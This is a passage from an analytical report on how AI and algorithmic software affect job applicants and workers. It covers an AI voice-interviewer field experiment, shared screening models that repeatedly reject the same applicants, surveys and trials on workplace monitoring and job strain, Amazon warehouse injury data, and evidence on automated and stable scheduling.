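The number of applications also limits how much recruiters can correct a ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters shortlisted 18 to 31% of applicants from the bottom half of a ranking when applications were relatively few. In their own data, each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so a poor score usually meant rejection.

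### A field experiment with AI interviewers

A researcher has to follow real applicants through to the job to find out how software affects them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) did this in *Voice AI in Firms* with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter (13,557), an interview with an AI voice agent (40,103), or a choice between the two (13,396).

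The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. In every condition, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. The experiment therefore measures the effect of using an AI interviewer, but not the effect of letting AI decide whom to hire.

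| Outcome, as a share of everyone assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Extra people per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 10 |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 10 |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 8 |

In relative terms, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. All three differences were highly statistically significant. The company's recruiters had mostly expected AI to produce equal or worse results.

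The transcripts suggest that the AI's interviews led to more offers because they covered more topics. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, and recruiters ended far more interviews early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. But the recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they compared its interviews with their own. They gave applicants interviewed by AI slightly higher scores and put more weight on the language test. Some of the extra offers may therefore reflect how recruiters treated the new kind of interview.

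If recruiters had been more lenient, they would probably have hired more people who soon left. But among those who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the human group. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision also reports that the productivity of those hired did not fall. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, calls the productivity result narrower. Staying for a month is also mainly a measure of success for the employer, since a worker may stay because she likes the job or because she has found nothing else.

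Applicants rated the AI and human interviews similarly overall but found the AI less natural. Among survey respondents, 3.3% of the AI group reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of the human group. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and few of them reported discrimination. The AI broke down in 7% of its interviews, and applicants refused to continue talking to it in 5%.

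Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI over a recruiter. The AI could interview them immediately, while interviews with a recruiter had to be scheduled, which weakens the evidence that applicants preferred a machine. When people didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower average test scores than those who chose a recruiter.

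The design deals fairly well with displacement. Recruiters made offers to anyone above a quality bar, and the company's clients steadily needed staff, so an offer to one applicant didn't necessarily take one away from another. The gains may not carry over to a company with a fixed number of vacancies. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended, though the company had no role in the analysis.

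### Later experiments and the applicants who drop out

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently with similar jobs. A follow-up that Chicago Booth describes in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* draws on the same 70,000 applicants. The closest later evidence comes from two experiments by Aka and colleagues on junior technical jobs at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work.

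In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report on them. Hiring managers who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. They passed 46% of the candidates recruiters had chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so it is barely significant at the 5% level. The second experiment added the AI interview to a live hiring process with 34,493 applications. The difference there was 20 points, but its standard error was 11.8, so it could be due to chance.

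About 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so the employer saved time partly by using the applicants' time. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. Asking applicants to record their answers without an interviewer cut the number who continued by more than half. The best-qualified applicants dropped out too, and the decline was largest among women.

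Much of this deterrence may come from adding a stage or from talking to nobody, since the Philippine applicants would have had an interview either way. The evidence on AI evaluation conflicts. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), an online experiment, found that fewer people applied when a language model took part in the evaluation, and that the drop was larger among women. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci had found that women were more likely to complete an application if AI rather than people would assess it, apparently because they expected human evaluators to be biased. A study that looks only at the people interviewed would miss both effects.

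### Rejection by every employer that shares a model

An applicant who fails one employer's screening can try another, but may fail again if that employer uses the same software. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the possible result "outcome homogenization". In the extreme case, some applicants get interviews everywhere and others get none.

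Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to two employers, and each employer's program wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Qualified applicants | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by the first employer | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly rejected by the second employer | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly rejected by exactly one | 180 | 0 |
| Wrongly rejected by both | 10 | 100 |

Each employer's audit would find the same 10% error rate in both columns, although ten times as many people lose both chances when the errors are identical. In general, if each program has an error rate e and the errors have a correlation ρ, the share of qualified applicants whom both reject is

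e² + ρe(1 − e)

With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 3.7%, or 37 people. Two employers therefore don't need identical programs for the problem to arise.

Bommasani and colleagues measured repeated rejection using the records of pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Each applicant had a single identifier, so the researchers could track one person's results across employers. They counted an applicant as rejected if pymetrics did not recommend them, since employers rarely considered applicants who weren't recommended.

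Of the people who applied to four positions, the programs rejected 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, the programs rejected 4% for all ten. The researchers also calculated a baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected for every position exceeded it at every number of applications. A different model assessed most of these people each time, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models often assessed the same performance.

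Some of the excess rejections are not mistakes, because some applicants are less suitable for most jobs and careful human recruiters working independently would also reject them more often. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of who could do the work. They note that repeated rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment matched what independent decisions would produce, and suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. However, Kline and colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing. This weakens the comparison because it removed the differences in quality that would lead independent employers to reject the same people.

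Applying more widely helps, but it takes more effort. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful person was recommended by 52 of them, though a recommendation only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter. In simulated applications to jobs like those each person had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

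An audit that combined all the employers' results wouldn't reveal the problem, and could also hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants. But 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.80 that was also statistically significant, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

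Some theorists doubt that monoculture leaves more people without work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if each firm hires the best candidate still available, someone the first firm rejected may get the second job, because the first firm's hire is no longer available. The number of people without a job then stays the same, although different people may be left out. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model in which a shared algorithm improves the average outcome for applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* accepts that its argument is much weaker where every firm applies the same fixed cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues used a fixed cut-off to analyse the pymetrics scores. Even if the number of jobs never changes, shared errors can keep the same qualified person out of work for months, whereas independent errors spread the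 rejections over many people.

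## Workplace monitoring: what surveys, trials and injury records show

Applicants who pass screening software may then work for years under software that measures them. Researchers have studied the effects of this monitoring mostly by surveying managers and workers. They have also run a few trials, and they can study injuries using employers' records.

### From a recorded call to a payslip

Monitoring software can record how long people work, how fast they finish tasks, where they are, what they say to customers and whether they look tired. Some of these records are by-products of software bought for another purpose. A shop's payment system keeps an itemised log of sales, and a delivery app keeps a trace of each trip (Houeix, 2026). An employer can later use either to check on staff.

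Call centres already use software much like the bank's scoring program. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 UK call centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording. The recordings typically go through sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the feelings people express. Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of their calls, but the software can score every call. Employers say this is more consistent and objective, and it can help show where agents need training.

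The scores can then affect pay. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-based measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent with £1,900 a month in fixed pay and £250 in variable pay, that would be at most £100, or just under 5% of total pay.

Some agents reported that their scores fell after the software arrived, and that nobody explained why. Developers and managers usually say that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many representatives suspect that it also reacts to tone and accent and puts neurodivergent agents at a disadvantage. An evaluator could settle part of this disagreement by adapting the matched-application test, having people with different accents read the same script and comparing their scores.

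In some call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a bad score, and agents seemed less negative about the software where this was easy. Elsewhere a review is hard to get, and many managers have a limited understanding of how the algorithms work. These accounts come from interviews with union representatives at eight call centres, who probably hear more from unhappy agents than contented ones. The 81.3% figure is for recording, so the share of agents scored by software may be lower.

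### Why managers and employees give different figures

Estimates of how common such software is depend heavily on whom researchers ask. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey that asked mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software, from setting schedules to monitoring fatigue. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software for at least one of these purposes. Stan's *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (2026) reports that the polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, covering 6,047 firms and workplaces of 20 or more people.

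| Firms using software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 79% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |

In Japan, 40% of firms used at least one tool and 1% used software to sanction poor performance. The overall figures for the United States and Europe are fairly close, but American firms typically used many more tools. More than three quarters of them had ten or more of the 15, while European firms typically had three to five. Part of the American total could come from managers who answer yes to most items on a long list.

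Employees report much lower figures. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency Eurofound, uses a 2024 survey of people at work. Among employees in the EU, 19% said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it determined their working hours.

These figures are compatible with the OECD's because one survey counts firms and the other counts people. Suppose ten firms have 100 employees each, and eight of them use software to monitor 20 people each. Then 80% of the firms use monitoring software, but it monitors only 16% of the employees. The respondents also have different information, since a manager may know that the firm bought a tool without knowing how many people it affects, and an employee may not know that software scores her.

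Survey results depend on how the question is worded, even when all the respondents are workers. In Eurofound's survey, 10% of workers said that a computer program determined when they had to work "to a large or some extent". In AIM-WORK, a survey of more than 70,000 EU workers that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2024 and 2025, 24% said that digital tools allocated their working time automatically, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. A nurse whose manager corrects a roster drafted by software could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which uses a broad definition of algorithmic management, puts the share of EU workers exposed to it higher still, at 42.3%.

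Surveying managers rather than workers probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the United States and Europe. When the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed nearly 1,300 American workers, more than two thirds reported automated surveillance or monitoring, and about a third reported that software managed their tasks or schedules. The size of the gap remains uncertain because the survey's questions differed from Eurofound's.

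### Job strain

Surveys can also measure whether people who work under such software are worse off. Eurofound uses the concept of job strain, which occurs when the demands of a job exceed the resources the worker has to meet them. Demands include a fast pace, upset customers and long hours. Resources include control over one's work and support from the organisation. A call-centre agent may cope with 80 calls a day if she can pause after a bad one and pass a hard one to a colleague, but the same workload could be too much without those options. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Telephone Survey 2021* (2025), about 30% of workers were in strained jobs.

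Employees subject to any of the three kinds of software reported higher demands of almost every type, with the largest differences in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. The results for resources were mixed. Eurofound also examined whether each kind of software was associated with more strain, and whether it eased or worsened the consequences of strain.

| Function | Association with job strain | Outcomes for employees in strained jobs |
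|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | Strong | More exhaustion and conflict between work and family, less engagement |
| Task allocation | Weakest of the three | No detectable difference |
| Scheduling | Strong | Slightly better than expected |

The scheduling result looks contradictory, but the two columns answer different questions. A simple model makes the difference clear. Let S be 1 if a person's job is strained and 0 if it isn't, let M be 1 if software manages her in a given way, and let E be her exhaustion:

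E = b₀ + b₁S + b₂M + b₃(S × M)

Suppose exhaustion averages 30 points out of 100 with neither strain nor monitoring, 50 with strain alone and 33 with monitoring alone. If the two effects added up, people with both would average 53. If they average 56 instead, b₃ is 3, and monitoring makes the harm of strain worse. Eurofound found this pattern for monitoring, though the extra harm was small. For scheduling, b₃ pointed towards less harm. People whose hours are set by a program are more likely to be in strained jobs, but those who are do slightly better than the separate effects of strain and scheduling would predict.

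Eurofound describes the scheduling result as only marginally significant, and chance can easily produce one result like this when researchers test several functions against several outcomes. If the effect is real, it may be because a program produces a more regular roster than a harried manager does. Experiments that change people's schedules are a better test.

In a Joint Research Centre paper published in July 2026, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani used the AIM-WORK data to study specific practices across all 27 EU countries. They found that algorithmic management generally went with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. Software that controlled how people did their tasks, and how fast, was most strongly linked to less discretion and more intense work. This may explain why Eurofound found so little for task allocation, since a program that only tells a warehouse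 worker which shelf to visit next leaves her more freedom than one that also sets a time limit for getting there.

Outcomes tended to be worse where employers combined several practices than where they used only one. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright, 2025) similarly found that some combinations of tools had no significant link with working conditions, but that conditions were generally worse where employers used every type of tool at once. The results differed considerably between countries, possibly because their labour institutions differ.

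### Demanding jobs attract monitoring

None of these results shows that the software caused the strain. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* is cross-sectional, so researchers can compare monitored workers with unmonitored ones but can't see how the same person fared before the software arrived. Employers may instead be installing monitoring where the work is already hard.

Suppose 1,000 people work in call centres and 1,000 in archives. Strain affects 40% of the call-centre agents and 20% of the archivists, whether or not anyone monitors them. Employers monitor 80% of the agents and 10% of the archivists.

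| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents in strained jobs | 320 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Archivists in strained jobs | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 |
| All workers in strained jobs | 340 of 900 (38%) | 260 of 1,100 (24%) |

In this example, strain is 14 percentage points more common among monitored workers, even though monitoring has no effect on anyone. Comparing agents only with other agents would remove the gap. This comparison would not help if the bank had installed its program first on the complaints line, where agents were already exhausted, because they would still be compared with calmer colleagues in the same occupation.

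Two other problems could distort the link between monitoring and strain, in opposite directions. Exhausted agents may notice and report monitoring that contented ones forget about, which would exaggerate the link. But a survey of current employees misses those who found the monitoring unbearable and left, which would understate it. Eurofound and the Joint Research Centre agree, which makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of one questionnaire, but all three problems apply to both.

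### Effect sizes across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, including some with better designs than a single survey. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples. Electronic monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10) and slightly higher stress (r = 0.11). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

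To see how small this is, suppose half of a workforce is under monitoring and stress follows a normal distribution within each half. A correlation of 0.11 then corresponds to a difference of

2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.22

standard deviations. About 54% of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with about 46% of the others. Spread over millions of people, even a difference of this size would matter, but it gives little support to the idea that monitoring usually makes people ill.

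Electronic monitoring includes both counting completed orders and training a camera on someone's face, so an average over such different practices can also hide serious harm from some of them. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020; final version in *Personnel Psychology*, 2023), found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively. Most of the studies available to both teams came before employers could use a language model to analyse every call, so their averages may not apply to today's software.

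### Trials that add or remove monitoring

Random assignment prevents the demands of a job from determining who is monitored. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, divided workers in an online labour market into low and high performers, then randomly varied whether they were under digital surveillance and whether they received a justification based on their earlier productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on average performance. Output fell when workers received no such justification, both when surveillance was present and when the researchers removed it. That fits Ravid and colleagues' result on transparency. But output mainly concerns the employer, and it could stay the same while workers' stress rose.

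In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang studied new hires at a Chinese car manufacturer, some of whom were randomly assigned extra monitoring. Managers rated the performance of workers who received it higher, but more of those workers quit. The resignations are evidence about the workers' welfare, since quitting meant giving up a wage. According to VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring*, the extra monitoring consisted of visits by an independent team, so the trial shows how workers react to closer observation by people. Monitoring by software may affect them differently.

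Researchers can also study monitoring by removing it. At a large German bakery chain, many workers disliked the checklists they had to complete. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, asked workers and managers how much time each checklist took and how valuable it was. The company then removed two of the lowest-rated and most time-consuming checklists from a randomly chosen half of its shops. In those shops, sales rose and far fewer shop managers left, with no increase in measurable problems.

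The gains coincided with greater trust and commitment, and did not seem to come from the time saved. They occurred only in shops where regional managers had predicted that removal would work. Friebel and colleagues report that the company later dropped a checklist that staff found demeaning but kept one that helped to coordinate production. The checklists were not AI, and the company chose to remove ones that people already disliked. Removing a popular or useful control could have had the opposite effect.

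These three trials provide better evidence of cause than the surveys, but they involved online tasks, human visitors and paper-style controls. None of them tested an AI score that affects pay. A call centre could test one by introducing it in stages, in random order, and giving every agent a questionnaire on strain before and after it is introduced.

### When monitoring helps the worker

Monitoring can also protect people, as Clemens (2025) argues in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He imagines a hospital where software warns staff about a patient's infection before the patient arrives, reminds them to wash their hands, and uses heart-rate monitors to suggest when they need a break. The example is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence of how often staff would benefit.

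Whether a heart-rate monitor helps a nurse depends on who sees its data and what they do with it. If only she gets its alerts to rest, and she is able to rest, she probably benefits. If the ward manager uses the same data to decide who can handle extra shifts, she has reason to take it off. An alarm that wakes a drowsy lorry driver would protect other people too, so an evaluator should count crashes that injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as injuries to the lorry driver.

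Closer monitoring may also improve work that customers depend on. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a pair of field studies on electronic monitoring, call quality was better when assessments were more frequent. Better calls benefit the customer and the employer, but the worker gains only if they share that benefit with her or if the feedback makes her job easier.

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said algorithmic management improved their decisions. But nearly two thirds of those whose firms used it had at least one concern, and 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical or mental health. Because managers use these tools and have reasons to defend them, their concerns are stronger evidence than their approval.

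### How injury rates work

Injury records avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys, because a broken wrist does not depend on how someone phrases a question. American employers report injuries as a rate per 100 full-time workers:

rate = recorded cases × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 is the total hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with 60 recorded cases in 1.5 million hours therefore has a rate of 8.0 cases per 100 full-time workers. Using hours instead of headcount matters in warehouses because they hire many temporary workers before the holidays. If 1,500 people worked there at some point in the year, dividing by headcount would give only 4 cases per 100 people, even though they worked, on average, half the hours of full-time staff.

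A single site's rate also varies by chance. If injuries happen independently, a yearly count of 60 typically varies by about its square root, or roughly 8 cases. A rise in the rate from 8.0 to 9.0 after a warehouse introduced a faster quota could easily be due to chance. Comparing many sites over several years would make a real change easier to detect.

Under-reporting is harder to correct. If workers report the same share of injuries before and after a change, both recorded rates are too low, but the percentage change between them is still correct. Monitoring may change that share, though, because workers worried about their scores may not report a sore shoulder or take time to have it treated. Suppose the true rate rises from 10 to 12 injuries per 100 workers while the share reported falls from 60% to 45%. The recorded rate then falls by 10%, from 6.0 to 5.4, even though the true rate has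 risen by 20%.

Injury and illness totals can also mislead for other reasons. American private employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses for 2025 than in any year since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). But Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026) shows that respiratory illnesses fell by 67.6% in a single year, and all illnesses by 26.1%. A company that introduced monitoring in 2025 might have seen its total fall simply because fewer workers caught an infection. An evaluator of a work quota should look separately at the injuries that a faster pace could cause, such as strains from lifting and repeated movements.

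### Robots, pick rates and injuries at Amazon

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines take over much of the heavy lifting and long walking, while people pick items at a pace Amazon measures. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses than at traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. The data covered more than 140 American Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

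Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones included sprains and repetitive strain, which often led to lighter duties instead. The effect on the total therefore depends on the mix. If severe injuries make up a share s of all injuries at a traditional warehouse, the proportional change in the total is

0.77(1 − s) − 0.40s

Total injuries would rise whenever s is below about 66%. With an even split, they would rise by about 18%, even though workers would have far fewer of the most severe injuries. A company that counted only injuries with lost working days would report a large improvement.

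Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to the faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes their analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites often found the work better and less exhausting than at older warehouses. But some had to pick items at two to three times the rate expected elsewhere, and the repetition left some burnt out. Minor injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. A US Senate interim report called such peaks a "major cause" of injuries, according to Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics*.

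The study is good evidence on the combined effect of automation and pace, but it can't fully separate the effect of the quota from that of the robots. Amazon also didn't assign robots to warehouses at random. If it put them in its busiest buildings, some of the extra strains could have happened without the robots.

OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a rate of 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon warehouses in 2020, compared with 2.5 at Walmart's, and puts Amazon's rate at nearly double that of other companies' warehouses. It also cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. Fortune (2019) reported that an earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which examined records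 from 28 warehouses in 16 states, also found more injuries at robotic sites.

The union figure seems to contradict the 40% fall in severe injuries, probably because the two sides define severity differently. If the critics count an injury as serious when it leads to lighter duties, their total includes many of the strains that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. The critics' figures also compare whole groups of warehouses that may differ in size, workload and how readily they record injuries.

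Amazon replies that it designs its robots to make work easier and safer. It says it uses employee feedback when testing how hardware and software changes affect safety, and that it has signed a National Safety Council pledge to reduce injuries to muscles, joints and tendons by 2025. Brady, an Amazon executive, told Fortune that safety was the top priority and that engineers considered ergonomics from the start of the design. Gutelius, a researcher at the University of Illinois, answered that she rarely heard workers describe the result that way.

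The fall in severe injuries supports Amazon's claim that robots can remove dangerous tasks. Its testing procedure and its pledge are weaker evidence, because neither shows how many people got hurt. To answer the criticism about pace, Amazon could lower the required pick rate at randomly chosen robotic warehouses and publish the rates of severe and minor injuries. The robots would be the same at every site, so any difference would come from the lower rate.

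## Automated scheduling: effects on workers and their families

Employers also use software to decide when people work, which affects their sleep, income and home life. A Eurofound survey found that employees whose hours are set by software are more often in strained jobs, but it can't show whether the software caused the strain. Better evidence comes from an experiment and several laws that made schedules steadier.

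### From a sales forecast to a shift

Scheduling software starts by forecasting how many customers will come in each hour, using past sales, the season and planned promotions. It then turns the forecast into a staffing target. If it predicts 60 customers between noon and 1 p.m. and one assistant can serve 20 an hour, the target is three assistants. Finally, an optimiser searches for the cheapest set of shifts that meets the targets:

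minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ aⱼₜxⱼ ≥ dₜ for every hour t

Here xⱼ is the number of people working shift j, such as 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and cⱼ is the cost of one such shift. aⱼₜ is 1 if the shift includes hour t and 0 if it doesn't, and dₜ is the target for that hour. The employer can add other conditions, such as workers' availability, rest periods or a weekly budget of hours. Factors left out of the formula don't affect the result, so cⱼ stays the same even if a worker has to find a babysitter at a day's notice.

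Suppose a shop's regular staff cover all but the busiest hours, which Ana covers four days a week. Quiet and busy weeks alternate. The shop then sets a minimum shift of four hours.

| | Quiet week | Busy week | Total over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 12 hours | 4 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 20 hours | 64 hours |
| Four-hour minimum | 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 hours | 4 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 20 hours | 74 hours |

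Ana's weekly hours vary by three hours instead of eight. The shop plans for ten more hours, which at £13 an hour costs £130, or 1% of a four-week payroll of £13,000. But if the shop has a fixed budget of hours, it may take those ten hours from one of Ana's colleagues.

The planned cost also leaves out how schedules affect workers' productivity. *Call to Duty* reports that servers at a restaurant chain were 4.4% less productive on schedules made in real time, possibly because they put less effort into selling extra dishes. A scheduling model that accounted for this loss gave more servers longer notice and could raise expected profit by up to 1%.

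### Measuring how steady a schedule is

An evaluator can calculate the main measures from published schedules and time-clock records:

notice = date of the shift − date the employer published it

cancellation rate = published shifts the employer later cancelled / all published shifts

hours instability = (most weekly hours − fewest weekly hours) / usual weekly hours

*Work attendance anxiety, precarious work schedules, and job satisfaction* uses the last formula over a month. Ana's instability is (20 − 12)/16 = 0.50 without the four-hour rule and (20 − 17)/18.5 = 0.16 with it. One week of holiday could distort this measure, since it depends only on the weeks with the most and fewest hours. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of weekly hours by their mean, uses every week. The four-hour rule lowers Ana's from 0.25 to 0.08.

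Each measure can improve while workers gain nothing. An employer could cut its cancellation rate by publishing fewer shifts and adding the rest at the last minute, so an evaluator should count late additions too. Who made the change also matters, because a student who swaps a shift before an exam makes her hours less regular but is probably glad to have the choice.

### The Gap experiment

The clothing chain Gap let researchers test steadier schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes this small cluster trial. The researchers randomly assigned 25 stores to the new practices or to a control group. The other three, where they had developed the practices, stayed in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 controls. Store managers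 agreed to take part before they knew which group their store would be in.

Managers in the treatment stores tried to introduce five practices. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Shifts had standard start and end times across the store. Each person's days and times were to change less from week to week. A core team got a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Gap also paid for extra staff hours in 13 of the 19 stores, where the researchers expected more staff to raise sales.

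Just before the experiment, Gap had told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a store could cancel a few hours before they started. Both groups had these protections, so the experiment measures only what the other five practices added.

| Measure | With the practices | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts starting or ending at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
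| Staff with a say in which days they worked | 75% | 66% |
| Standard deviation of scheduled weekly hours, final quarter | Under 6 hours | Nearly 7 hours |
| Average scheduled hours per week | 16.6 | 17.7 |

The first and last rows compare weeks with and without the practices, and the other two compare treatment stores with control stores. Schedules became modestly steadier, but staff were scheduled for about an hour less work a week, and about half of the part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. The 77 people in the core teams, however, went from working an average of 21 hours a week to 26.

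Median sales rose by 7% in the treatment stores, and sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. Overall staff turnover did not change, but more of the experienced staff stayed, which Williams and colleagues think explains the higher productivity. The later peer-reviewed analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good*, compared stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers carried out the practices. It estimated a productivity gain of 5.1%, from 3.3% more sales and 1.8% less labour, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The article attributes the labour saving to greater effort and less lateness. However, working fewer hours may reduce the pay of hourly staff.

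Workers' sleep quality also improved, as Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) note in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*. The health evidence is weaker than the sales data because it comes from surveys that only about half of the staff answered. Of the 760 people who responded, 290 answered both before and after the change.

HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that Gap did not commit to stable scheduling after the study's results came out, and that it cut workers' notice of their schedules from two weeks to ten days. A company may therefore leave schedules unstable even when steadier ones seem profitable.

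### Head office, managers and the program

Changes in the number of shoppers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in Gap stores' payroll hours, although retailers often blame unstable schedules on customers. Managers named three causes that came from head office: wrong information about deliveries, late changes to promotions, and visits by senior executives. Staff also added some instability when they called in sick or swapped shifts.

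No figure exists for the program's share. The remaining 70% includes all of these causes, and the program's output depended on people's decisions. Head office set each store's hours budget from a sales forecast, and the program distributed those hours among the staff who had said they were available. If a store went over budget, its name appeared in red in an email to the whole district.

The program made steadier schedules harder to achieve. Managers could not copy one week's schedule into the next without overriding the program, and it did not account for what each worker was good at. Managers in the treatment stores overrode part or all of its schedules more than half the time. But Gap also used the program to protect staff, by changing the settings so that managers could not enter on-call shifts. The practice stopped at once. The two-week notice rule, which relied on managers, took longer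 to become routine.

### Seattle's law and its comparison groups

About 27% of US employees get less than two weeks' notice of their schedules, according to a survey cited by the National Women's Law Center (2025), a campaign group. Several cities and the state of Oregon have passed what supporters call fair workweek laws. These laws generally require employers to publish schedules in advance and pay extra for late changes (Brookings, *How to design predictable scheduling laws*).

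*Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) found that service workers with unstable schedules slept worse, but such workers often also have low pay and insecure jobs, which could affect their sleep too. Seattle's scheduling law, which took effect in 2017, gave researchers a way to separate the effect of schedules from these other factors. It requires shops and restaurants whose owners employ at least 500 people worldwide to give hourly workers two weeks' notice of their schedules.

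Harknett and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit these workers for surveys. In Seattle, they surveyed 754 before the law and 747 and 441 in the two following years. The comparison group started with 5,394 workers at the same companies in 24 other large metropolitan areas. The study estimated the law's effects using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Seattle with the change elsewhere. Last-minute changes without extra pay fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and 6 points in the other areas.

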